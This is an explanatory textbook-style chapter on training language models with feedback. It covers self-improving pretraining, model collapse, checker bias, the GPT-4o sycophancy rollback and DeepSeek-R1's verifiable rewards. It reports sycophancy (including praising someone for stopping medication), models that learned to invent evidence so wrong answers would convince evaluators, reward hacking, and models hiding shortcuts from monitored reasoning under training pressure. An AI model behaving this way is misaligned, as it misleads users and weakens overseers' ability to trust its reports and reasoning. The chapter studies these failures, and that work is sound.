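Models generated most of the fine-tuning data, and it needed a lot of cleaning. Early rounds contained too many emojis and exclamation marks, and too many answers that began with an apology. Meta wrote rules to remove or rebalance them. It also rated each example with the reward model and with a Llama model prompted to grade it. The two ratings often disagreed, and Meta found that keeping examples that scored well on either one caught the most good examples.

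For code, Meta at first kept only answers that an earlier Llama model had given full marks for both correctness and style. Test results fell, mainly because the filter removed a disproportionate number of hard problems. The researchers recovered the loss by revising answers to the hardest problems until they passed the filter.

### Bringing the judge into pretraining

Rejection sampling starts after pretraining, when a model has already learned many habits from web text. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) propose scoring earlier, in a method they call self-improving pretraining. They split each document into 128-token pieces, and the model makes several attempts at writing the next piece from the text so far. The candidates are these attempts, the document's real continuation and, in some versions, a rewrite of that continuation by an existing post-trained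 model. Another post-trained model scores the candidates. In the main experiments, direct preference optimisation then makes the highest-scoring candidate more likely and the lowest-scoring one less likely.

The new model's attempts are poor at the start, so the judge mostly picks the original or rewritten text. As training goes on, the model's attempts win more often. Rewriting only the continuation has an advantage over deleting unsafe documents, because the model still gets the unsafe beginning as input and learns to continue it with safer text.

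The researchers gave the judge different instructions for each aim. It compared candidates in pairs for quality and gave a yes-or-no answer for safety. For factuality, it checked each candidate against the document's real continuation and gave 1 point for no false statements, half a point for a possible false statement and 0 for a definite one.

Human preferences enter this process only indirectly, through the training of the judges. One judge, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, had extra training in recognising quality. The researchers had a larger Llama model spoil passages of web text, then trained the judge to pick the original over the spoiled version. The human-written original was treated as the better answer, so nobody had to choose between the two.

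Most of the experiments began with a pretrained Llama 2 model of 1.4 billion parameters. The table compares this model with the same model after further ordinary pretraining and after self-improving pretraining. Each row comes from a run aimed at the quality named in the first column. All figures are percentages or scores out of 100.

| Aim | Measure | Starting model | More ordinary pretraining | Self-improving pretraining |
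|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | Wins against the starting model | 50.0 | 49.0 | 86.3 |
| Quality | Average on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning | 47.6 | 46.8 | 50.8 |
| Factuality | Average on factuality tests | 42.3 | 44.0 | 57.6 |
| Safety | Average on safety tests | 76.9 | 75.5 | 91.1 |

Factuality rose by 36.2% and safety by 18.5% relative to the starting model. Each needed its own reward, because training for one did not improve the other.

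OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B judged quality and factuality during training and also judged most of the final tests, so some of the gain may reflect its biases. With eight attempts per passage, the model trained with the smaller Llama judge won 72.1% of comparisons judged by GPT-OSS-120B, compared with 84.3% for the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B as judge. Most of the improvement therefore carried over from one judge to another. The remaining gap could reflect those biases or GPT-OSS-120B being the better judge.

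Scores on tests with fixed answers improved less. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam where guessing scores 25, the model trained for quality went from 26.4 to 28.3. Like the small InstructGPT, it wrote much better answers without learning many more facts. The safety score rose from 68.0 to 93.4 on held-out text from the training corpus, but only from 39.5 to 49.0 on a set of plainly unsafe requests.

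Tan and colleagues also trained the 1.4-billion-parameter model from scratch, with only one attempt per passage. With ordinary pretraining, the model beat the original Llama model 1.3% of the time. When a judge chose between the model's attempt and a rewrite, the win rate rose to 32.4% and the safety score rose from 85.2 to 97.5. Training on the rewrites alone, without a judge, produced nearly all of the safety gain, with a score of 96.7, but little of the quality gain, with a win rate of 1.6%.

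### The extra computation

Self-improving pretraining takes far more computation per token of text than ordinary pretraining, which processes a 128-token continuation once. With 16 attempts per continuation, the model writes 2,048 tokens, and the quality judge, a 120-billion-parameter model, compares all 120 possible pairs of attempts. At 256 continuations per update and 2,000 updates, learning from about 66 million tokens of original text takes about a billion generated tokens and 61 million comparisons. Llama 2's annotators, by contrast, made 1.4 million comparisons in total.

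Results kept improving up to 16 attempts, where the researchers stopped because of the computation required. Comparing every attempt with a single reference needs only 16 comparisons instead of 120 or more, but in the safety runs it lowered the win rate on ordinary text from 73.6% to 59.6%.

Tan and colleagues accept that the method is slow. They argue that it may still be the better choice in the long run, because computation keeps growing and ordinary pretraining will stop benefiting from that growth once text runs out. Their experiments don't test this directly. A direct test would fix the amount of text and compare the method with other uses of the same computation, such as larger models or ensembles.

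### Rewards from the text itself

Other researchers have used reinforcement learning in pretraining without relying on a judge's preferences. They reward the model for reasoning that helps it predict what comes next in existing text.

Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) call their version reinforcement pre-training. The model reasons at length before predicting the next token, then receives a reward of 1 if its prediction matches the real text and 0 otherwise. For example, after "Electric force grows with charge", the correct prediction is "size". The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model on the text of 4,428 competition mathematics problems and their solutions, skipping tokens that were easy to predict. On the hardest tokens in held-out problems, its accuracy rose from 20.4% with ordinary prediction to 23.8%, about the same as a 32-billion-parameter model.

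An exact match is a harsh standard, because the same idea can usually be put in several ways. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces RLPT, a method in which the model predicts a whole sentence and another model checks whether the prediction means the same as the real one. RLPT raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 31.3 to 39.4 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 20.6 to 27.2 on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition.

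Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, need no check at all. Their reward is the increase in the logarithm of the real next token's probability when the model thinks first:

reward = ln P(next token, after thinking) − ln P(next token, without thinking)

The reward is 0.69 if thinking raises the probability of the real token from 0.25 to 0.5, and negative if thinking lowers it. The probability without thinking comes from a slowly updated copy of the same model. In a test on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, RLP raised the average score on mathematics and science from 30.3 to 36.0, while ordinary training on the same text raised it to 30.9. The researchers also compared the two methods using equal computation, which Tan and colleagues did not do. RLP still did better, even though ordinary training used 35 times as much text.

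Later training reduces these gains. RLP raised a 12-billion-parameter model's score on science tests from 34.5 to 57.3, but the 23-point gap shrank to less than six after the versions with and without RLP went through the same post-training. RLPT's lead on the AIME likewise fell from 6.6 points to 2.3 after further reinforcement learning. These methods partly bring forward an improvement that post-training would have made anyway.

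Rewarding a model for matching existing text avoids relying on a judge's tastes, but it makes that text the standard of quality, so correctly predicting a false sentence earns as much reward as predicting a true one. Self-improving pretraining can reward a continuation that is better than the original, but only if the judge can recognize that it is better. Tan and colleagues use both approaches. In another part of their work, a judge rewards the model when its reasoning leads to a continuation that matches the real one. After this stage and ordinary post-training, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 38% on five reasoning benchmarks, compared with 12% for a model that had only the final reinforcement learning.

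Reinforcement learning can improve a language model early in pretraining. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch and applied reinforcement learning to copies saved along the way, rewarding correct final answers to mathematics problems. It raised the score of a copy trained on only 4 billion tokens from about 2% to 18% on grade-school problems, although some runs at that stage failed to improve. The gains were smaller on harder problems, but adding 10 billion tokens of text rich in mathematics to pretraining increased them much more than making the model four times larger did. Reinforcement learning therefore helped the model get more out of its training text, but did not remove the need for text on the subject.

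### Model collapse

Developers who replace human text with model output risk making their models worse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, found that training each model indiscriminately on text from the previous one causes what they call model collapse. Rare content disappears first, and later models converge on a narrow range of output that has little in common with the original text.

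Sampling alone can cause the loss. Suppose a phrase appears in one of every 1,000 answers, and a developer trains the next model on 1,000 answers from the current one. The chance that the phrase never appears in them is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If it doesn't appear, a model that reproduces its training data perfectly will never write it, and no later model can recover it. Common phrases almost always survive. Over many generations, variety shrinks even though no step favours any answer. Real models also make errors, which later models copy and add to.

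The researchers tested this with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, had it write a continuation for each block of text, trained the next model on those continuations, and repeated the process. Later models became worse at predicting the original articles. They wrote more and more text to which the first model assigned a high probability, along with some strange text that it would never have written. When each generation also trained on a random tenth of the original articles, the decline was minor.

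Self-improving pretraining shows that a model can collapse quickly without a judge. As a control, Tan and colleagues trained their model on one of its own attempts at each passage, with nothing to compare it to. The model began writing meaningless strings of words and symbols. Its safety score reached 99.5 because meaningless text is harmless, but its win rate fell to 2%.

These experiments used unselected output. In *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, another chapter of his textbook, Lambert writes that collapse in practice mostly comes from training on one model's repetitive, unfiltered text. Developers largely avoid it by mixing in human text, using several models, removing duplicates and filtering strictly. A reward model can do the filtering.

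### How good the checker has to be

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out how accurate a checker has to be. Let p be the share of a model's answers that are wrong. The checker passes a share φ of the right answers and a share ψ of the wrong ones. The share of right answers among those it passes is then

(1 − p)φ / ((1 − p)φ + pψ)

Suppose that 30% of answers are right, and that the checker passes 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it passes 27 right ones and 14 wrong ones. Even this fairly unreliable checker raises the share of right answers from 30% to 66% (27 of 41).

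For a simple task with only two possible labels and unlimited data, Feng and colleagues proved that a model trained on the remaining answers becomes perfectly accurate as long as

p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

This condition holds exactly when more than half of the answers that pass are right. With these numbers the limit is 0.82, above the error rate of 0.7. Without a checker, the limit would be 0.5, and the same answers would teach the model to get everything wrong. Real tasks have many possible answers and limited data, so the change is gradual instead of sudden.

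The researchers also tested a small model that predicted the eigenvalues of matrices, numbers that a program can calculate exactly. The model was accurate to within 1% on 20% of problems. When it generated 50 candidate answers for each problem, at least one was that accurate 60% of the time. But the candidate it gave the highest probability was accurate only 19% of the time, so the model's own probabilities were not a reliable way to pick out good answers. A new model trained on 10 million unchecked answers did worse than the original, while training on answers that had passed an exact check nearly doubled the accuracy.

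Their other experiment, on news summaries, is harder to interpret. The researchers trained a Llama 2 model on an eighth of a dataset, had it summarize every article in the dataset, and kept the eighth of its summaries that shared the most words with the human-written ones. A model trained on those summaries did better than one trained on all the human summaries. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites this among the evidence that checked model output can sometimes be better training data than a full set of human text. But the check required the human summaries, so people still had to write them.

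Checkers that had no access to the human summaries gave mixed results. A Llama 3 model was hardly better than random selection, although it wrote better summaries than the Llama 2 model. Keeping the summaries to which the Llama 2 model had assigned the highest probability worked better, perhaps because these were easier to learn from. Feng and colleagues concluded that a stronger model is not necessarily a better checker for a weaker one.

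Meta found that it needed outside information when it trained Llama 3 to write code. The 8- and 70-billion-parameter models improved greatly when trained on a larger model's code, but the largest model, with 405 billion parameters, did not improve when trained on its own code and sometimes got worse. Meta then had the model write tests for each solution, ran the code, and returned any errors to the model for correction. About 20% of solutions were wrong at first but passed after correction. This process produced roughly a million programming dialogues, which helped the largest model learn from its own work. The tests could be wrong too, since the model wrote them, but running the code provided information the model did not already have.

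### How a checker's bias enters the next model

The effect of repeated filtering depends on whether the checker's mistakes are random. In the same example, if each new model exactly reproduces the mix of answers it trained on and the checker makes its mistakes at random every time, each round multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. The share of right answers rises from 30% to 66%, then 90%, then 97.5%.

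Now suppose that the checker always makes the same mistakes. For example, it might pass wrong answers only when they sound confident and reject right answers only when they admit some doubt. After one round, 66% of answers are right, as before. But all the remaining wrong answers sound confident, so the second round removes nothing and the share stays at 66%. Confident wrong answers have grown from 14% of the original model's output to 34%, and right answers that admit doubt have disappeared.

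| Share of right answers | Random mistakes | Consistent mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30% | 30% |
| After one round | 66% | 66% |
| After two rounds | 90% | 66% |
| After three rounds | 97.5% | 66% |

A single round does not reveal the difference. If the developer measures progress with the same checker, the model trained on consistent mistakes appears perfect, because every answer passes.

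*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for a model that estimates numerical quantities. The checker accepts data close enough to its own estimate of the right values. Suppose the true value is 10, the model's first estimate is 12, and the checker accepts anything within 3 of 9. The model generates data around 12, the checker rejects more of the high values than the low ones, and the model's next estimate is lower. The estimate improves until it reaches 10, then gets worse as it moves towards 9, where it settles. A stricter checker changes how fast this happens but not where the estimate settles.

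Early gains can still be large. The researchers trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times on its own filtered images. Its digits then looked about as good as those from a generator trained on 60,000 real images. Retraining without a filter ruined the digits. The improvement came from the checker's knowledge, so it could continue only as far as that knowledge was right. Gains also levelled off or reversed when the researchers fine-tuned a small language model to summarise news.

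The amount of filtered text also matters. In simulations by Feng and colleagues, a weak checker gave the best results with about 10,000 selected examples, and adding more made the model worse. *Spend Wisely* (2025) reports that when a reward model selected the same amount of text in every round, performance rose and then fell. Increasing the amount each round made the decline less likely but did not always prevent it.

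None of these adjustments corrects the checker. To correct it, developers need information from outside the loop, such as the result of running a program or new human judgements of the latest answers. If the annotators prefer the wrong answer, new judgements only pass that preference on to the next model.

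## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: a model trained to please

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily, behaviour that researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and traced the problem partly to a new reward based on users' own ratings.

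### What OpenAI changed and what its tests showed

OpenAI trains its chat models on a combination of reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

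A made-up example shows how an added signal can make a model more flattering. Suppose someone asks about a bad business plan. The main signal gives a frank answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.4, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.2 and 1.0. If the thumbs signal has half the weight of the main one, the frank answer scores higher, 1.1 to 0.9. If the two have equal weight, the flattering answer scores higher, 1.4 to 1.2, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

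OpenAI reported that, besides complimenting users, the new model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. In one conversation that users shared, it congratulated someone for stopping their prescribed psychiatric medication.

OpenAI's tests before the release had shown little sign of the problem. Results on its standard tests, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding and chat, were generally good, and a small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. But such trials rely on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. These measure much the same thing as the new reward, so a model that had learned to please users would do well on them.

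Some of the staff who tried the model by hand said its behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its changed tone and style. The company had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but nobody explicitly flagged it and no release test measured it. OpenAI gave more weight to the good results from users than to these impressions and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

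By Sunday 27 April, the problem was clear. Late that night, OpenAI reduced the worst effects by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then changed its release checks. The safety tests that could block a release had mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. The company said that problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality could now block a release too, even when user trials looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, add a trial phase for volunteers and give more weight to hands-on testing. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

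OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It did not publish how heavily it weighted each reward signal or how much more sycophantic the model had become, so we don't know how much of the change came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

### How training enlarges a small preference

People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them to a more accurate one. A reward model trained on their choices learns to score agreement higher. Training the language model to raise that score can then make it agree with people much more often than their fairly weak preference for agreement would suggest.

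Suppose two answers are equally good except that one agrees with the user, and people choose that one 56% of the time. By the usual formula for paired comparisons, the agreeing answer scores 0.24 points higher. If the original model was equally likely to give either answer, the best policy under the standard objective, with a KL penalty of strength τ, gives the agreeing one with probability

0.56^(1/τ) / (0.56^(1/τ) + 0.44^(1/τ))

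With τ at 1, this is 56%, the same as people's own split. It rises to 92% with τ at 0.1 and 99% with τ at 0.05, so what people prefer only slightly, the policy does almost every time. This happens even though the reward model in this example predicts people's choices perfectly. In the over-optimisation that researchers measured with simulated judges, by contrast, the reward model gave wrong scores to unfamiliar answers.

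In practice, people also value accuracy, which can outweigh the pull of agreement. How often it does so is a matter for measurement.

### How often flattering answers win

Sycophancy was a known problem well before the GPT-4o update. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and found it in all of them. When a user responded to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Anthropic's Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%.

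To find out whether human feedback encouraged this, the researchers analysed 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's public preference data. They had GPT-4 describe each pair of answers by 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive, and fitted a statistical model to predict people's choices from those features. This model predicted 71.3% of new choices correctly, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. A single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by up to about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the most predictive features. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred.

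The researchers then tested whether the reward model used to train Claude 2 scored flattering answers above true ones. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user stated one and asked for a comment. The flattering answer agreed with the user and argued the case convincingly. It scored higher than a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. A correction that also explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the flattering answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the flattering answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

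Crowd-workers compared the flattering answers with the explained corrections, without internet access. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognise. None of them was the user who held the mistaken belief, and such a user might be more reluctant to choose a correction. However, the flattering answers were unusually persuasive, because the researchers had used a reward model to pick each one from 4,096 attempts.

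The Claude 2 reward model could rank a sycophantic answer above a truthful one. In one experiment, a model instructed to flatter wrote 4,096 answers to each prompt, and the reward model ranked them. On the hardest misconceptions, its top-ranked answer was sycophantic about 75% of the time. With an ideal judge that always chose a truthful answer if there was one, the figure was about 25%. So for roughly half of the hardest misconceptions, the model had written a truthful answer but the reward model ranked a sycophantic one first.

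Optimisation increased only some forms of sycophancy. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to tailor its feedback on a text to the user's opinion of it, and to repeat users' mistakes. But when the researchers used the same reward model for best-of-n selection among an ordinary model's answers, the selected answers were less likely to repeat users' mistakes or adopt their wrong answers. Claude 2 was somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so pretraining and demonstrations probably contributed.

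Sharma and colleagues tested one remedy that required no new human judgements. They began every conversation that the reward model scored with a short exchange in which the user asks for truthful answers. Best-of-n then selected more truthful answers. The reward model could evidently detect some of the falsehoods, but its scores had given too little weight to truth.

### Making wrong answers convincing

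A model can also win approval by making a wrong answer harder to recognise. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks, using models of about 7 billion parameters. In one task, the model read a story of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

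The researchers used two reward models for the questions. One was trained on people's judgements of such arguments, and the other was a general model trained on users' choices in Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots. For the programs, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. They had noticed that people usually check a program with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

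People then judged the answers from before and after reinforcement learning, without knowing which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers judged the answers to the questions, with three minutes per answer. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs, which they could run, with ten minutes per program. The last column of the table covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

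| Task and source of the reward | Change in answers people accepted, in percentage points | People's error rate, before and after | Wrong answers people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

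The models' actual accuracy barely improved. With the task-specific reward model, people did worse than chance. They used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the programs than before, so they had not become careless.

The trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and supported them with more believable invented evidence. In one example, the model made up a quotation full of statistics about the economic benefits of free access to research, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The trained models also wrote programs that were harder to read, and some incorrect programs passed every test the evaluator wrote.

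The setup for the question task had serious flaws, however. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the stories off after a few hundred tokens during training. For 86% to 88% of the questions, the remaining text was not enough to determine the answer. The reward models were given none of the story. The policy could seldom work out the right answer, and the reward models could not check it, so the main way left to raise the score was to sound persuasive.

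Chandna and colleagues reran the experiment that used the general reward model. They gave both models the whole story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories short again, accuracy remained close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluation or rerun the other two experiments. About a third of the programming prompts had also been cut short.

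The original figures therefore apply to training in which neither the policy nor the reward model has enough information to identify the right answer. People did accept more wrong answers, but the size of the increase is a poor estimate of the effect in ordinary training, where developers supply the relevant text. Similar conditions could still arise on tasks too hard for annotators to check.

### The preference for long answers

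Reward models also learn to favour longer answers. People have some reason to choose these, since they often contain more useful detail, but a policy can add words without adding anything useful. Wang and colleagues call length and agreeableness "survivor features", meaning superficial traits that still affect the score after training has reduced many human considerations to one number. A policy can usually produce such traits more easily than better reasoning.

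In the Reddit summarisation study, the reward model undervalued edits that made a summary better but shorter. Wen and colleagues cite a later experiment by Singhal and colleagues in which a language model trained on a reward model built from Stack Exchange upvotes wrote longer answers of lower quality.

### When more comparisons help

In the Reddit study, the reward model did not accurately predict people's preferences. More comparisons can correct this, especially if they include good short answers and poor long ones. But on hard misconceptions, people may choose the wrong answer. A reward model that predicts their choices perfectly will then reward falsehoods, and more comparisons of the same sort will not help.

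More comparisons can even make things worse. Suppose each person has a 60% chance of choosing a false but agreeable answer over a true one. With ten comparisons, there is about a one in six chance that most of them favour the true answer. With a thousand, there is practically no chance, so the reward model will almost certainly learn to score the false answer higher.

Sharma and colleagues suggest combining several people's judgements on each pair, but this has a similar limit. If five people each independently have a 40% chance of choosing the false answer, the majority will choose it 32% of the time. If each has a 60% chance, the majority will choose it 68% of the time. For questions that most people get wrong, developers need better-informed judgements, for instance from experts or people with more time and access to sources.

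The thumbs-up and thumbs-down data in the GPT-4o update probably reflected what users thought of the answers at the time, so collecting more of it would not have solved the problem. Users also differ from paid annotators, as Chandna and colleagues point out. An annotator can follow instructions to check facts, while a user may be rating an answer about their own beliefs or plans. OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which would be more useful here than collecting more feedback because it would change what the feedback measures.

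### Newer measurements of agreement

Agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy, and earlier measurements often failed to separate the two. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, used a language model to grade whether a user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. In a check on 299 examples, the grader matched the majority of three human judges 92% of the time.

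The researchers applied it to three collections of human choices. The table shows how often the chosen answer was more or less agreeable than the alternative, and the difference in percentage points. The last column gives the same difference for moral or personal claims that the grader judged invalid.

| Dataset | Who chose | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Difference | Difference on invalid moral or personal claims |
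|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's preference data | Crowd-workers | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of the site | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement was weak, and it was often strongest where the user was right. But Chatbot Arena's users clearly favoured agreement with invalid moral claims, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured disagreement. The datasets differ in their prompts, instructions and participants, so we can't tell which of these caused the difference. Still, the comparison suggests that a developer can reduce the bias by changing how it collects the data.

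A reward model may learn that agreement is good in general even when each choice in its training data is sensible, because if most users in the data are right, the better answer will usually agree with them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend measuring how strongly a dataset favours agreement with valid claims and, separately, with invalid ones, then giving less weight to the parts that reward unwarranted agreement. They did not test this by training a model on rebalanced data.

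AI judges can introduce the same bias. The researchers asked a Claude model to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The request did not mention sycophancy, but the instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained versions of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, each with a judge that followed instructions for one of 20 such values or for its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the models trained for the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of answers, compared with 36.9% for the models trained for the opposites. The gap had grown steadily from 0.3 percentage points at step 10.

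That effect is modest, especially since the researchers deliberately picked values likely to produce it. Of 20 randomly chosen values, some raised sycophancy and others lowered it. The experiment shows that an AI judge can reward sycophancy by accident, but not how often this happens when companies train their products.

Information about the user had a larger effect. The researchers placed a one-paragraph profile of the user before a message written to tempt the model into agreeing with that person. Inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7.0 percentage points across 14 models, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. When 32,000 tokens of unrelated technical conversation separated the profile from the message, the total increase was only 2.4 points.

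OpenAI reported in 2025 that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but it had no evidence of a broad effect. The Meta results make a general effect more plausible, though they come from invented users and messages designed to provoke agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that assistants should leave out or rewrite the profile when a question calls for factual correction. Training evidently matters a lot too, because the 14 models' rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 48% even without a profile.

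### Penalising what a model writes about its shortcuts

Penalising the signs of bad behaviour can also teach a model to hide it. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text sometimes reveals that a model is earning the reward without doing the task as intended. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) examines a small training run that put direct pressure on this written reasoning. The run did not contribute to any released model.

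Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related terms appeared in the reasoning, fell by 61%, but solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, unmentioned ones became about four times as common. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without that pressure, which suggests that the pressure caused the decline.

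The training signal depended on what was visible, as it does when an annotator judges an answer only by how convincing it looks. The model could score higher by writing less about its shortcuts while still taking them.

Anthropic has accidentally trained on its models' written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), at least twice. According to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the company exposed this reasoning to the training signal in about 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. Any such training makes a model's reasoning less reliable as evidence of how it reached an answer.

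## DeepSeek-R1 and after: replacing the human comparison

Developers can avoid some of the problems of human judgement by rewarding answers that pass a definite check. For example, a program can compare a mathematics answer with a known solution, or run code against tests. Researchers call these scores verifiable rewards. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used them to train DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on mathematics. People didn't have to compare answers in these subjects, although they had written most of the questions and solutions. For tasks without a definite check, developers increasingly use AI judges, which often work from written principles or checklists.

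### Why DeepSeek used checks for reasoning

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, gave two reasons for not using learned reward models in mathematics, code and logic. In long training runs with such models, they had seen reward hacking, meaning that the policy scored well without doing what the developers wanted. Retraining the reward model would also have taken a lot of computation and complicated the process.

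This mattered because the training run for their first model, R1-Zero, had 10,400 updates and produced about 5.3 million answers. An answer key, unlike a learned reward model, is as accurate for the last answer as for the first. When *Nature* published the work in September 2025, a researcher interviewed for Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* said that readers' preferences are subjective and therefore a poorer basis for rewards than problems with verifiable answers.

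DeepSeek's reasoning data consisted of about 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 coding tasks, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. The team left out mathematical proofs because it was hard to tell whether they were correct.

Building a check can take work too. The official tests for 7,655 programming competition problems were not public, so DeepSeek had an earlier model write candidate tests. The team used programs known to be correct to remove faulty tests, then kept the tests that exposed mistakes in programs known to be wrong. This process relied on existing solutions, but once a problem has good tests, they can be used to mark any number of new answers with almost no human work.

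### One training step

Each step of R1-Zero's training used 32 questions. The model wrote 16 answers to each, and a program gave every answer a reward of 1 if it was correct and 0 otherwise. A second, equally weighted reward went to answers that kept the reasoning and the final answer in separate marked sections.

The algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, then compared each answer's reward with the average for its group of 16:

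advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Suppose four of the 16 answers are correct and all 16 follow the format, so the format reward cancels out. The correctness rewards average 0.25, with a standard deviation of 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.43, or about 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.58.

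| Correct answers out of 16 | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

Training strongly reinforces a rare success, but a question that the model always gets right or always gets wrong contributes nothing, so good training questions are ones the model can sometimes solve. Proximal policy optimisation usually needs a second network, often about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. Using the group average instead saves memory and computation.

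DeepSeek kept a weak KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001, and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. The penalty therefore slowed changes to the policy without tying it to the original model. With a learned reward model, this would risk over-optimisation.

### R1-Zero's results

R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters, and had no demonstrations to imitate. During training, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a math competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 64 answers to each problem raised this to 86.7%. Both figures were well above the average score of human competitors. On the hardest of five levels in MATH, another set of competition problems, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%.

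The model's answers also became much longer. The model increasingly checked its own work, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" appeared five to seven times as often as at the start of training. The reward depended only on the result and the format, so it didn't reward checking directly, but answers that included checking were evidently more likely to be right.

At an assumed rental price of $2 per processor-hour, the run cost $202,000. That is less than half the price Lambert gives for a smaller contract for human comparisons, though it excludes the much larger cost of pretraining.

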